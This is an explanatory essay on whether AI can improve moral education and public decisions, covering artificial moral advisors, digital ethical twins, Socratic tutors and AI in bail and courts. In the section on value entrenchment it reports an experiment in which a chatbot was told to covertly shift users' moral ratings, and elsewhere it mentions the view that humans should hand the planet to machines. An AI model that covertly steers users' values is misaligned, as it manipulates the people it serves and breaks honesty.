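# Can AI improve moral education and public decision-making, and what would the systems have to be like?

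## What the proposal is and what would count as improvement

Moral enhancement means deliberately making people better at moral judgement, motivation or conduct. Its oldest form is moral education, which builds a person's own capacity to notice moral considerations, reason about them and act on them. Since about 2015, several philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence could do some of this work. AI developers and senior judges have since argued that it could also help courts, public agencies and democratic debate. The systems they have in mind range from simple scoring formulas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language.

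### The case for it

The argument starts from the claim in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) that people are "suboptimal information processors, moral judges, and moral agents". Someone who cares about the environment may not know whether a cup is recyclable or where a bin's contents go. Racist intuitions can distort the judgements of sincere egalitarians, and a person who opposes violence may turn aggressive when their blood sugar is low. Governments show similar failings. In the 1990s they imposed military quarantines during plague outbreaks in Zaire and India but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death, because sudden and unfamiliar dangers alarm people more than constant ones. Software that gathered the relevant facts quickly and applied the same criteria every time could correct some of these failings. It would help least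 with the aggressive person, because a lack of advice isn't what causes the aggression.

Before AI entered the discussion, most of the debate on moral enhancement was about drugs and other biomedical ways to raise altruism or lower aggression. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) instead proposed software that would monitor bodily and environmental factors that affect decisions, alert users to their biases and advise them according to their own values. They argued that because each user supplies the values, nobody has to settle first on a single account of right action. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, objected that such a system is too weak to guide behaviour. He proposed a program that gives users moral arguments drawn from established theories such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare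 they produce. *Cognifying Education* (2025) argues for using AI in schools because a single teacher can rarely present the full range of moral perspectives, and a program can compare a student's answers to many ethical questions and find inconsistencies.

One of the fullest statements from a developer about AI in law and government is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The law aims to be impartial, Amodei writes, but its vague terms have to be interpreted by people, who have biases. Ordinary code could never apply a phrase like "cruel and unusual punishment", but he writes that AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He suggests that AI work alongside judges rather than replace them, with researchers inspecting the systems for hidden bias.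 He also imagines AI that helps citizens find common ground, and AI that helps each person get every public service they are legally entitled to.

Amodei calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and he sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. In a January 2026 sequel, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, he called it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems have the maturity to handle the power that AI will bring.

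Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, estimates that about 15 million people there have a civil dispute every year, even if only with a utility company or an online seller. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicts that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do, and far more quickly and cheaply. He has conceded elsewhere that most countries have neither built nor tested such programs. A fair test of the proposal must also count the people harmed by slow and expensive justice.

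### Four roles

The proposals give AI quite different jobs. An adviser recommends an option and leaves the choice to the user. A tutor tries to make the user better at choosing without help. A mediator sets out the views of people who disagree and looks for positions they could share. A decider makes the decision itself. Deciders already exist. The online marketplace eBay settles about 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them reportedly without human intervention, and Vos noted in his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* that AI already sets the amount of some pensions and benefits.

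What counts as success depends on the system's role. If a user still consults a system after ten years, it may be an excellent adviser, but it has failed as a tutor. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of AI agents in group discussions of moral problems, attributes their educational value to structuring how people reason together rather than settling the outcome. At the extreme, some writers want machines to take over. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) cites the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who holds that machines will so far surpass humans morally that humans ought to hand the planet over to them.

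Systems can also drift from one role to another. An adviser becomes a decider in practice once its user stops checking its advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can result from workload rather than laziness. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, expects that a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to review will end up approving them, because there won't be the time or money to do anything else.

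### Why improvement is hard to measure

A doctor who adopts a new test can learn later whether the patient had the disease, but for most moral questions no later event reveals the right answer. Nothing that happens after a woman reports her brother's fraud proves that she was right to report it, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether an adviser improved her judgement. Philosophers do not agree on what would make an answer correct. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses the argument that any AI giving moral advice implicitly takes a side on whether moral facts exist independently of human attitudes. Letting users supply their own values avoids some of this difficulty, but Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that users would then assess the advice by the same criteria that produced it.

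People use at least five standards to judge improvement, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from applying different ones.

The most exact measure of improvement is how accurately a system predicts an outcome that can later be checked, such as whether a defendant returned to court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, focuses on risk prediction for this reason. The correctness of a legal opinion or the right size of a damages award is much harder to measure.

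A choice is consistent with a person's own values if it fits the principles that the person holds on reflection. A vegetarian who unknowingly orders soup made with beef stock falls short of this standard. The standard's weakness is that a consistent racist meets it.

Quality of reasoning concerns how someone reached a view, whatever the view is. Tests of it include whether the facts are right, the argument is valid, the concepts are clear and the person has considered how others would experience the result. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that real moral enhancement involves much more than learning the right thing to do, and that an assistant must expose its users to good reasoning.

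Parents and governments often care most about conduct, meaning what people go on to do, but it cannot be the only measure of improvement. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) discusses an imaginary computer, the "God Machine", that lets people act freely except where they would cause great harm or injustice. People in such a world would behave far better than we do, without necessarily having learned anything. Lara regards changes of behaviour that bypass a person's own reflection as control, not enhancement.

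Legitimacy is a property of procedures, and it matters most for public decisions. A legitimate procedure gives the people subject to it reason to accept its results, even results they oppose. Vos told Scottish judges that justice depends as much on people's confidence in the system as on precise outcomes. He would let machines make judicial decisions only after legislation and with the parties' informed consent, however good the machines become.

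### One bail decision by five standards

A system can do much better by one of these standards than by another, as bail decisions show. A judge must either release an arrested person on a promise to return or demand a cash deposit, and a formula supplies a risk score based on age and criminal record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 arrested people would commit a new offence if released. A rule that releases everybody is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95 per cent. A score that recommends cash bail for 100 people, including 30 of the 50 future offenders, is only 91 per cent accurate, because it makes 90 mistakes by burdening 70 people needlessly and missing 20 offenders.

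So the useless rule beats the informative score on accuracy. Whether the score is still the better guide depends on how many needless cash demands one is willing to accept for each offender identified, which cannot be settled with data. Setting the cut-off involves the same choice, because somebody has to decide whether a 20 per cent or a 45 per cent chance of a new offence counts as "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a normative question, not an empirical one. Accuracy therefore involves a value judgement, even though it looked like the one purely factual standard.

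The results on the remaining standards are mixed. The formula always treats identical records the same way, which suits a judge who values treating like cases alike. But it takes no account of remorse, so a judge who thinks remorse matters would go against her own principles by following it. If she copies the recommendation without thinking, her reasoning gets worse even when the decision is right, and if she ignores it, her conduct doesn't change. Legitimacy suffers when an arrested person cannot find out how the score was calculated, because they then have little chance of contesting it, even if the formula has an excellent record of prediction.

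### Human alone, human with AI, AI alone

To learn whether AI advice improves decisions, researchers have to compare people deciding alone, people deciding with the AI's advice, and the AI deciding alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical method for this comparison. Most earlier studies examined only whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or biased. That does not show whether the advice improves people's decisions, because an accurate system does not necessarily make its user more accurate.

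Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a judge and a system each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the judge is right in 10, and only the system is right in 20, so the judge scores 70 alone and the system scores 80. Now suppose the judge sees the system's advice, and it can change her mind only in the 30 cases where they disagree. If she never yields, she stays at 70, and if she always yields, she reaches 80. If she yields only when the system is right, she scores 90 and beats the system. If she yields only when it is wrong, she drops to 60, which is worse than with no advice. The system's accuracy is 80% throughout, so her score depends on how well she can tell when to trust it. Automation bias is one way she can fail at this.

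Evidence from courts suggests that this difficulty is real. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the advice did not change a bail judge's error rate.

Even in bail cases, which have a later outcome, researchers can't observe how a person would have behaved on unconditional release if the judge demanded cash instead. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with it by giving the judge the advice in a random selection of cases. The number of needless cash demands equals the number of people who would have behaved well on release, minus the number whom the judge released and who did behave well. The first number is unknown, but random selection makes it equal on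 average, as a share of cases, with and without advice, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can therefore tell whether the advice helped without knowing how often the judge was wrong.

Improvement is rarely this easy to measure in ethics lessons and personal advice. A chatbot's high score on a set of moral dilemmas measures AI-alone performance, not the effect on people who consult it. A tutor's effect should be measured later still, when the pupil has to decide without the program.

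### Two worries

Value entrenchment is the fixing of particular moral or political values in a population or institution so that they become hard to revise. One language model can spread its makers' values to millions of people, far more than a teacher can reach in a classroom. Vos points out that the most widely used models come from the United States, centre on English and rest on American legal foundations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that such influence does not need long contact. In its experiment, researchers told a chatbot to shift users' moral ratings in a set direction without revealing that it was doing so. Savulescu and Maslen would answer that advice fitted to each user's values preserves pluralism. This addresses the fear of a single imposed morality, but Lara sees another danger. People are already reluctant to revise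 their values, and he expects them to become more reluctant once a trusted computer has based its recommendations on those values. Tailored advice could then entrench whatever each user already believed.

The other worry is that AI will displace deliberation, the exchange of reasons among people who must decide something together and are open to changing their minds. For individuals, the similar worry is deference, which means adopting an adviser's judgement without understanding the reasons for it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) objects that handing moral thinking over to machines deprives people of chances to develop their own. Defenders can fairly reply that everyone defers sometimes. Giubilini and Savulescu observe that people already ask themselves what someone they admire would do, and few of us could check the science behind a vaccine. How serious the worry is depends on whether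 a moral judgement is like a diagnosis, which is just as useful to a patient who does not understand it. The comparison seems reasonable for an isolated choice, such as which eggs to buy, but it fits badly where people owe each other an explanation. A council that adopts an AI's budget may get a good budget, but the residents whose library closes will want reasons from someone they can question and vote out.

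## The artificial moral advisor: advice tailored to the user's own values

One well-known design for a moral adviser bases its standard for good advice on a theory about what moral words mean. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to claim that an "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. The philosopher Jason Kawall notes that others have treated the eighteenth-century thinkers David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists.

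Firth's ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact (omniscience) and can picture and use all those facts at once (omnipercipience). It is disinterested, so it never favours a person or thing merely for being that particular one. It is also dispassionate and consistent, and it otherwise resembles a normal human being. Harrison, an early critic, objected in 1956 that nothing fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu respond in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017) that if no person can be an ideal observer, software might still come closer to the ideal than people do, and people could ask it for advice. They call this software the artificial moral advisor, a system that tells a user which option best fits the user's own moral criteria.

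### What the adviser keeps and drops

The adviser would be dispassionate because it only gathers and processes information. It could still advise on emotions, for instance that anger is a fitting response to an injustice. It would be consistent in that it would return the same advice whenever the criteria, relevant facts and request were the same. It would also be disinterested, unless users instructed it to favour particular interests, including their own. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that a program with such instructions might be serving immoral goals.

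They give up Firth's absolutism, under which an observer's moral statements contain no open or hidden reference to a speaker, such as "I believe" or "some people think". The adviser's statements always contain such a reference, so "You ought to go to this restaurant" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant".

The artificial advisor also lacks omniscience. Firth made his observer omniscient because any rule for selecting the morally relevant facts would assume an answer to what morality is. Working software has to select facts, and it does so using the user's values. For example, it would search menus for a vegetarian and wage records for a trade unionist. A program is not a normal human being either, so Giubilini and Savulescu assign that last property to the person and the program together.

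### From values to advice

Users could state a commitment directly, such as reducing animal suffering. Most people have no worked-out moral theory, so the program could also ask them what they would consider right in various situations and derive rules from their answers. Someone who wants to live as a good Catholic but doesn't know which principles apply could choose a version that Catholic experts had prepared. Couples could share their settings, so that the program reminds a man booking a restaurant that his partner is vegetarian. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version by Savulescu and Maslen in which users rank or weight the values on a ready-made list.

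After that the program works much like an ordinary restaurant finder. It takes in information about the surroundings, organises it by the user's criteria and runs the search. It then displays a single recommendation or a list of options ranked by how well they meet the user's standards. Giubilini and Savulescu note that an American group, the Humane Eating Project, already offers an app that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

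In a hypothetical example, a shopper who ranks animal welfare above workers' pay, and workers' pay above price, has to choose between two boxes of eggs. The program looks up farm inspections, wage data and shelf prices, then scores each box from 0 to 10 on each value, with a higher price score for the cheaper box.

| | Animal welfare | Workers' pay | Price | Total with weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | Total with weights of 80, 15 and 5 per cent |
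|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.7 | 7.05 |
| Box B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.35 |

If her ranking means that animal welfare always comes first and the other values only break ties, the program should recommend Box A. If it means that the values carry different weights, the answer depends on the weights. Box B wins with the moderate weights and Box A wins with the steep ones, though both sets respect her ranking. Box A is 2 points ahead on animal welfare, 5 behind on pay and 3 behind on price. It therefore wins only if twice the weight of animal welfare exceeds five times the weight of pay plus three times the weight of price, and few shoppers know whether their own weights meet that condition.

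The program still helps her, because she could never have found the wage data while standing in the aisle. But her ranking isn't enough to determine the choice. Either she supplies exact weights, which she probably doesn't have, or a designer does. Designers also have to decide why a farm gets an 8 rather than a 6, and what to do about a producer that doesn't publish its wages. Her personal advice will therefore depend partly on someone else's values, unless the program shows her both answers and explains why they differ.

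### Autonomy and reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and Maslen argue that tailored advice, unlike some biomedical methods, preserves the variety of moral views. They add that it makes people more autonomous by helping them overcome psychological limits that keep them from acting on their own values. A committed egalitarian whose racist intuitions distort her hiring decisions is not fully in control of her own conduct. A program that warned her about the distortion would give her more control and leave her free to ignore the warning.

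This argument treats autonomy as success in living by one's own values. Liu and colleagues object on the Kantian ground that autonomy requires people to be governed by their own reason. They argue that the user instead takes direction from an outside expert that holds only "a transient and noisy snapshot of my values". The egg shopper loses no more autonomy by learning from the program what the farm pays than she would by reading it in a newspaper, but she does lose some when the program decides, without telling her, how many points of animal welfare are worth a point of pay.

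Giubilini and Savulescu also claim that the adviser would help people reach reflective equilibrium, a term associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. A person reaches it by revising either their general principles or their considered judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In the narrow form, they do this within a single moral outlook, while the wide form also involves weighing that outlook against rival ones.

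Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a woman who wants to be altruistic in the utilitarian way, as effectively and impartially as possible. The adviser tells her to give half of her income to charity, which seems to her far more than duty requires. She might decide that large gifts are a duty after all, or she might settle on a third instead of a half. Either change brings her closer to narrow equilibrium. If she instead concludes that utilitarianism asks too much, and adopts the milder view that people must help others when it takes only a small sacrifice, she moves towards wide equilibrium. In each case, the surprising advice prompts her to reconsider her views. This gives Giubilini and Savulescu a partial answer to the worry that users will judge the advice by the criteria that produced it, because advice can follow from a person's principles and still show her that she does not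 accept them.

### Values that conflict and change

The design requires users to enter a reasonably stable set of values, which Liu and colleagues, psychologists and philosophers at the University of Edinburgh, argue they don't have. People's values conflict in ordinary life. For example, someone who opposes racial discrimination may also prefer to buy from minority-owned businesses. Values also change, sometimes gradually and sometimes within minutes, as many people's did when they watched the video of George Floyd's murder. Users can update the settings, but people seldom notice when their values shift, and until they notice, they get advice based on their old values.

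Liu and colleagues draw on research that attributes moral judgements to two interacting systems. One attaches learned values directly to actions, and the other predicts an action's consequences from the person's current understanding of the situation. How much each contributes varies with experience, time and the difficulty of the task. The same person can therefore judge near-identical cases differently, and she can never enter her true values into the advisor free of bias. People also attend closely to causes and intentions when they blame but to motives when they praise, although most think that praise and blame should mirror each other. A user who asked for strictly even-handed advice on both would be asking for something that conflicts with how people praise and blame each other.

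Liu and colleagues think this flexibility is useful because people need it to cope with new social situations, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu regard much of it as error. Neither view can be right about every case. It seems sensible for a parent to weigh honesty differently with a frightened child and with a tax inspector, but it is hard to defend a manager who judges the same excuse more harshly before lunch than after it. A useful adviser would have to tell these two kinds of variation apart, and a list of values does not contain the information needed to do this.

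The original design can partly address changes in users' values by prompting them to choose which criteria to apply on each occasion, rather than relying on an old list. But choosing every time takes effort, and the wording of the questions can sway users' answers. Being swayed by wording is one of the human weaknesses that the adviser should correct.

### How people would respond to the advice

Users would still have to judge even perfect advice for themselves. Liu and colleagues cite a large body of research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept information that suits one's outlook and attack information that doesn't. Psychologists have found it in beliefs about climate change, evolution and Covid-19 and in attitudes to refugees and Brexit, and more education did not reduce it. One set of studies found that people were also readier to act on an AI system's judgement when it matched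 their political and moral intuitions. Users might therefore accept the advice they like and dismiss the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". A version that learned from these reactions would do more harm, because it would increasingly offer what the user already favoured.

This objection especially weakens the argument from reflective equilibrium, because the surprising advice that was supposed to prompt reflection is also the advice that users have most reason to reject. Giubilini and Savulescu write that such advice would "force us to reflect upon our own moral criteria", but nothing in the design prevents the utilitarian donor from closing the app instead. However, the evidence against them is indirect. Most of it concerns factual beliefs and political attitudes, and it comes from people who were not consulting an adviser they had set up themselves.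 Someone choosing which eggs to buy has much less to defend than someone arguing about Brexit. Experiments are needed to find out how much a chatbot's advice influences people in practice.

The advisor is also weak at motivating people to act. A person who knows that she ought to visit her sick uncle but doesn't feel like going will get little from being told again. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that emotions serve partly as quick substitutes for calculation and partly to draw attention to moral features of a situation, and that software could do both jobs better. They concede that software cannot replace the approval with which a person endorses a judgement. Emotions also move people to act on their judgements, and for this role Giubilini and Savulescu suggest only supporting technology, such as sensors that warn users when their bodily state might lead to aggression.

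Liu and colleagues overstate the point about judgement when they argue that a user must already know what good moral advice is to tell it from bad, which would make the advice largely redundant. People often recognise a sound argument that they could not have found themselves, and much of the adviser's output would be facts that a user can check.

They do see promise in a narrower adviser for doctors. Medicine has trained ethicists who could help design one, large stores of patient records, and a widely taught framework of four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. But medicine's record with AI advice is less encouraging. Giubilini and Savulescu used IBM's Watson, a system that recommended diagnoses and treatments, to illustrate how their adviser might work. According to Liu and colleagues, Watson made some "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations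 for cancer treatment, and IBM shelved the project in 2020. Watson's only criterion for treatments was survival without disease, so it could not take account of what a patient valued. Balancing four principles would be harder than applying that one criterion.

### Consistent advice from bad values

A program that serves whatever values it receives will serve bad ones as well as good ones. It may even do more harm than no adviser, because inconsistency sometimes protects other people. A landlord who despises a religious minority may still let a flat to a family from that minority because he pities them when they meet. An adviser that reminded him of his principles would remove the family's chance of getting the flat.

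Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that their adviser would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. They therefore propose "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of moral experts would build into every version to stop it from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They argue that this doesn't require deciding whether moral truth is relative. Liberal societies already enforce respect, tolerance and the protection of life on everyone, including people who reject those principles, because people with different moralities have to live together. Killing or stealing may be justified in rare cases, but users would know that the adviser could not help with them.

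The landlord's request is harder to filter than one involving murder. It isn't violent, so only a filter against discrimination would stop it, and Liu and colleagues note that a simple rule against racial discrimination could also block the customer who prefers minority-owned shops. The designers would have to decide which of the two to allow. Each added filter protects more people from bad advice, but it also gives more influence to whoever chooses the filters and leaves users less room to follow their own values, which was the design's original attraction. Liu and colleagues expected that only governments or large companies could afford to build a general adviser, and they warned that a state could use one to keep its citizens' moral judgements close to an approved profile.

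Giubilini and Savulescu call the relativist view that all moralities are equally good indefensible. They present the tailored adviser as a first step, and suggest that later versions could move towards more objective standards by showing users the full consequences of their choices and suggesting other values. They even imagine it persuading users. That might improve the landlord's values, but then the claim that tailoring leaves everyone's values alone would no longer hold.

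### Deference and inspiration

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that a user who has good values and follows the advice may still be no better as a moral agent. They distinguish two ways of learning from someone else, deference and inspiration. Sonja learns by deference if she takes Rahij's word that it is raining, and by inspiration if he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself. They hold that moral advice improves people only when it works by inspiration.

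Landes and colleagues bring together three arguments against deferring on moral matters. Alison Hills argues that deference can pass on knowledge but not understanding. A child who accepts on authority that she must not steal from a friend, without grasping why stealing is wrong, won't know what to do when a case looks different. Iskra Fileva argues that members of a community share the work of finding out how to live and of correcting their authorities, so those who stop using their own judgement free-ride on everyone else's. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp argue that virtue grows only with practice. A man who becomes vegan because a philosopher friend told him to may behave well, but he doesn't do so out of his own concern for animals.

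Landes and colleagues therefore contrast authority machines with inspiration machines. An authority machine tells a diner to order the vegan pizza and not the steak. An inspiration machine might ask why she would choose one over the other, or point out which moral doctrine her answer resembles. The difference depends on whether the user treats the output as something to examine, not on whether it is phrased as a question, since "are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order and a blunt claim can start someone thinking. The user must also think the output is worth examining. In one example, Sonja laughs off a colleague's running joke that she has botched her statistics, but goes back to her data when a trained statistician says the same thing. An adviser therefore needs enough authority to be taken seriously, but not so much that it discourages thought.

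By this test they place the 2017 design among the authority machines, since its users don't need to understand how the advice follows from their values. They also fear that users will think their moral work is done once they have entered their settings. Without the program, these users would be back where they started, or worse off if their skills had faded, much as habitual reliance on GPS weakens people's ability to find their own way. They prefer an assistant that questions its users and leaves the verdict to them.

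Part of this dispute is about the definition of moral enhancement. Landes and colleagues count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives, so a program that merely finds the right eggs doesn't qualify, even though the hens benefit. Their arguments are also stronger against some kinds of advice than others. The egg shopper defers mainly about farming and wages, where nobody thinks deference is a vice, and she already understands why she cares about hens. A daughter who asks whether to move her father into a care home, and does what the program recommends, has deferred on the moral judgment itself, which is what Hills, Fileva and Howell care about. If her brother asks why she did it, telling him that the app ranked it first is not an adequate answer.

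Showing the adviser's reasoning might partly answer Landes and colleagues, who object to systems that give recommendations without reasons. But this would help only users who read the reasoning, and busy people consult an adviser partly to save time on reading.

### Advisers built on personal language models

Seven years later, in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Savulescu and three co-authors accept Liu and colleagues' point that values depend on context and change with experience. They criticise earlier proposals, including Giubilini and Savulescu's own, for relying on fixed inputs. Liu and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that a program able to follow each person's changing priorities might as well count as artificial general intelligence. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* proposes following those priorities with a language model given extra training on one person's life.

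iSAGE is a proposed "digital ethical twin". Users would choose its training material, which could include their reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas and records of their behaviour. When a user asked for advice, the system would state which values a person with this history seems to put first and which option such a person would probably choose. It would also give its reasons and its degree of confidence, so the user could dispute its account of their values. In one example, a user named Alex cares about family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE could point out that she is visiting her parents less often and suggest a video call. It could also tell her that over the past year her career has become more important to her relative to family.

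The first of these two messages to Alex treats her absence as a failure to live up to her values, while the second treats it as evidence that her values have changed. Her calendar is consistent with both interpretations. The original adviser was meant to help people whose conduct falls short of their principles, but a system that infers principles from conduct could miss that shortfall by revising its account of their principles to match what they do. iSAGE rightly leaves the interpretation to Alex. But she then needs the same honest reflection that people are said to lack, and she may find it hard to dispute a confident description of her from a machine that has read all her email. The proposal itself raises the possibility of self-fulfilling prophecies and mentions an environmentalist who gives up on the cause after learning how far she has fallen short.

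Landes and colleagues class iSAGE as an inspiration machine because it prompts people to examine themselves. Cristina Voinea is an author of both papers, so the assessment isn't independent. The system also gives advice on particular decisions, though, and whether a user defers to it would depend on her as much as on the design. The problem of bad values also remains, since a faithful twin of the bigoted landlord would capture his prejudices more accurately than any settings menu could.

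As evidence that such an advisor is feasible, *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* cites experiments in which language models predicted people's preferences from personal descriptions. In one, the model was right over 80 per cent of the time when it was confident. Predicting what someone will prefer is easier than telling which of her preferences she would stand by. When the paper appeared in November 2024, nobody had tested such models for personal moral guidance, and its open questions include how users would interpret and react to the advice.

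## The Socratic tutor: AI that asks questions instead of giving verdicts

A Socratic assistant is a proposed AI system that questions a user's moral reasoning and gives no verdict. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) describes one designed for people who want to become better at making moral decisions. Lara and Deckers accept that an AI adviser that applies its user's own values respects her autonomy, but object that she learns little from it.

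They object more strongly to letting machines make moral decisions outright, with people made to obey by a brain implant or the threat of punishment. Moral progress needs dissent, and a machine in charge would leave no room for it. A system that took over in the nineteenth century might still be enforcing that century's views on slavery and the role of women.

Their alternative borrows an image from Plato, whose Socrates compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people give birth to their own knowledge. The user always proposes the first answer to her problem, the program then looks for weaknesses in her case, and she always has the final word.

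### How the dialogue would work

Lara and Deckers list six things the program should do. It would compare the user's factual claims with scientific databases, since a moral judgement fails if it rests on a false premise. It would alert her when a word such as "death", "guilt" or "person" has several meanings. It would point out invalid arguments by setting out their logical form or naming the fallacy. It would tell her how the main ethical theories, common opinion and the law treat her problem, because strict logic sometimes leads people to absurd conclusions. It would use sensors to warn her if she was short of sleep, hungry or in a noisy room. Once she had decided, it would help her carry out the decision.

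Most of this would be questions, such as "Is this your last reason?" and "What do you mean with this word?" The idea has precedents in teaching software. One early program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. At intervals the program asked students whether doctors should grant his request, then showed material that might make them reconsider.

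The daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home could also use a Socratic assistant. In this invented exchange, she begins by writing that he should move because he is no longer safe at home.

The assistant asks why she thinks so, and she replies that he has fallen twice since Christmas. It asks whether people fall less often in the home she has in mind. She admits she has only assumed this, so the assistant finds the home's inspection reports. It then asks what she means by "safe". After some thought, she says she means both that he won't break a hip and that she won't lie awake waiting for the phone to ring.

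Next the assistant reminds her that last year she supported her father when he refused an operation, because it was his life. It asks why his refusal to move should count for less. The question annoys her, but she answers that the operation put only him at risk, whereas she is the one who drives over at two in the morning. The assistant asks whether she would still want him to move if someone else took the night calls, and she realises that she wouldn't. It explains what the law says about adults who can still make their own decisions. It also points out that it is past midnight and that she slept for four hours the night before.

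The next day she hires a night carer for three months. Another daughter might have answered the same questions and booked the place in the home, and either daughter could explain her decision to her brother.

This exchange was most useful when the program identified an important similarity between the operation and the move. Lara and Deckers give a reason to doubt that a program would do this. In one example, a man named Geoff, who has always eaten mussels, finds unknown animals on a beach that look like mussels. If one of them spoke to him as he lowered it into boiling water, he might be moved to spare it. Lara and Deckers think that a computer lacks the emotional sensitivity to recognise such a fact as morally important. But a program that can't tell which facts matter will also have trouble choosing what to ask about. Their best reply is that a missed question does less harm than a wrong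 verdict, because Geoff can still hear the animal for himself.

### Comparison with a human teacher

In his 2021 paper, Lara concludes that the assistant, which he calls SocrAI, would be better than a good human teacher asking the same questions, provided that designers take certain precautions. The imaginary teacher in his comparison knows philosophy, speaks well, can search the same databases and follows the same method.

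A program can search more information than a human teacher, work at any hour without getting tired, and switch languages. Lara expects it to be expensive at first, but the price might fall, as it did for mobile phones, or governments might subsidise it. He also thinks that violent, irritable or shy people may find a machine easier to deal with than a person.

SocrAI would apply only rules of good reasoning, such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for the facts, and would take no position on what is right. Lara rejects the objection critics might raise that this only trains people to argue well for anything, because many positions can't survive such tests. Several incompatible ones will, and he regards that variety as healthy. He also expects users to act on conclusions they have worked hard to reach themselves. Virtual reality could also put users in the position of someone their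 decision affects, to develop "cognitive empathy", which means understanding what another person thinks and feels, without necessarily wanting to help.

Lara conceded in 2021 that human teachers were much better at conversation than software, which was slow and missed much of what people imply. That weakness has shrunk. In the experiment in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, students discussed a moral dilemma by text with OpenAI's language model GPT-5, which posed as a fellow student, and fewer than three in ten detected it. But the messages averaged only about 14 words or word fragments, and it is easier to pass as human in messages that short than in an hour's tutorial.

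Lara's claim about neutrality has become harder to defend. He imagined designers writing the rules of reasoning into the program. A language model instead picks up moral attitudes from its training text, and its maker then adjusts them through further training. A company can instruct the model to ask neutral questions, but someone has to check whether the questions are neutral.

Lara also changed his mind about how friendly the tutor should be. He and Deckers had suggested giving it a "personality" like the user's, since people trust those who resemble them. By 2021 he wanted it not to imitate emotion or take a human or animal form, because users who grew attached to it could become dependent or easy to manipulate. This tutor would be rather cold and would keep finding fault. Lara admits that only people who already share Socrates' belief in examining one's life will be willing to use it.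 These people probably need it less than most. A school could require all its pupils to use it, but they would then be answering to satisfy their teacher, and the design depends on users who want to find their own mistakes.

Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) is an interview with Jon Rueda, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Granada, who defended the Socratic assistant in a paper with Bianca Rodríguez. They argue that people have good reasons to seek moral advice, and that the usual worry about deference does not arise because the assistant never tells anyone what to do. Rueda said in January 2023 that the assistant "hasn't been developed commercially", although some companies had contacted Lara about it. He also worried about what would happen to the data from such intimate conversations.

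### Tests with students

The experiments closest to this design test parts of it. In *Blackboard's AI Conversations and the Potential of Socratic AI Chatbots*, Clarke and Whiting (2026) studied 79 university students of primary education who discussed social justice with a questioning chatbot on Blackboard, a commercial teaching platform. The researchers coded the students' answers for common themes and found that, as the questioning continued, the answers became less superficial, more reflective and more attentive to context. This is encouraging, but almost anyone asked several follow-up questions will say more than they did at first. The improvement also appeared during the questioning, whereas a tutor has to improve how people think afterwards.

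In *Beyond Automation*, Degen and Asanov compared a Socratic tutor with a chatbot that had no special instructions. The participants were 65 trainee teachers in Germany who had to develop a research question. Those who used the Socratic tutor reported significantly more support for critical, independent and reflective thinking. However, the experiment measured how the trainees felt about the help, and their task had nothing to do with ethics.

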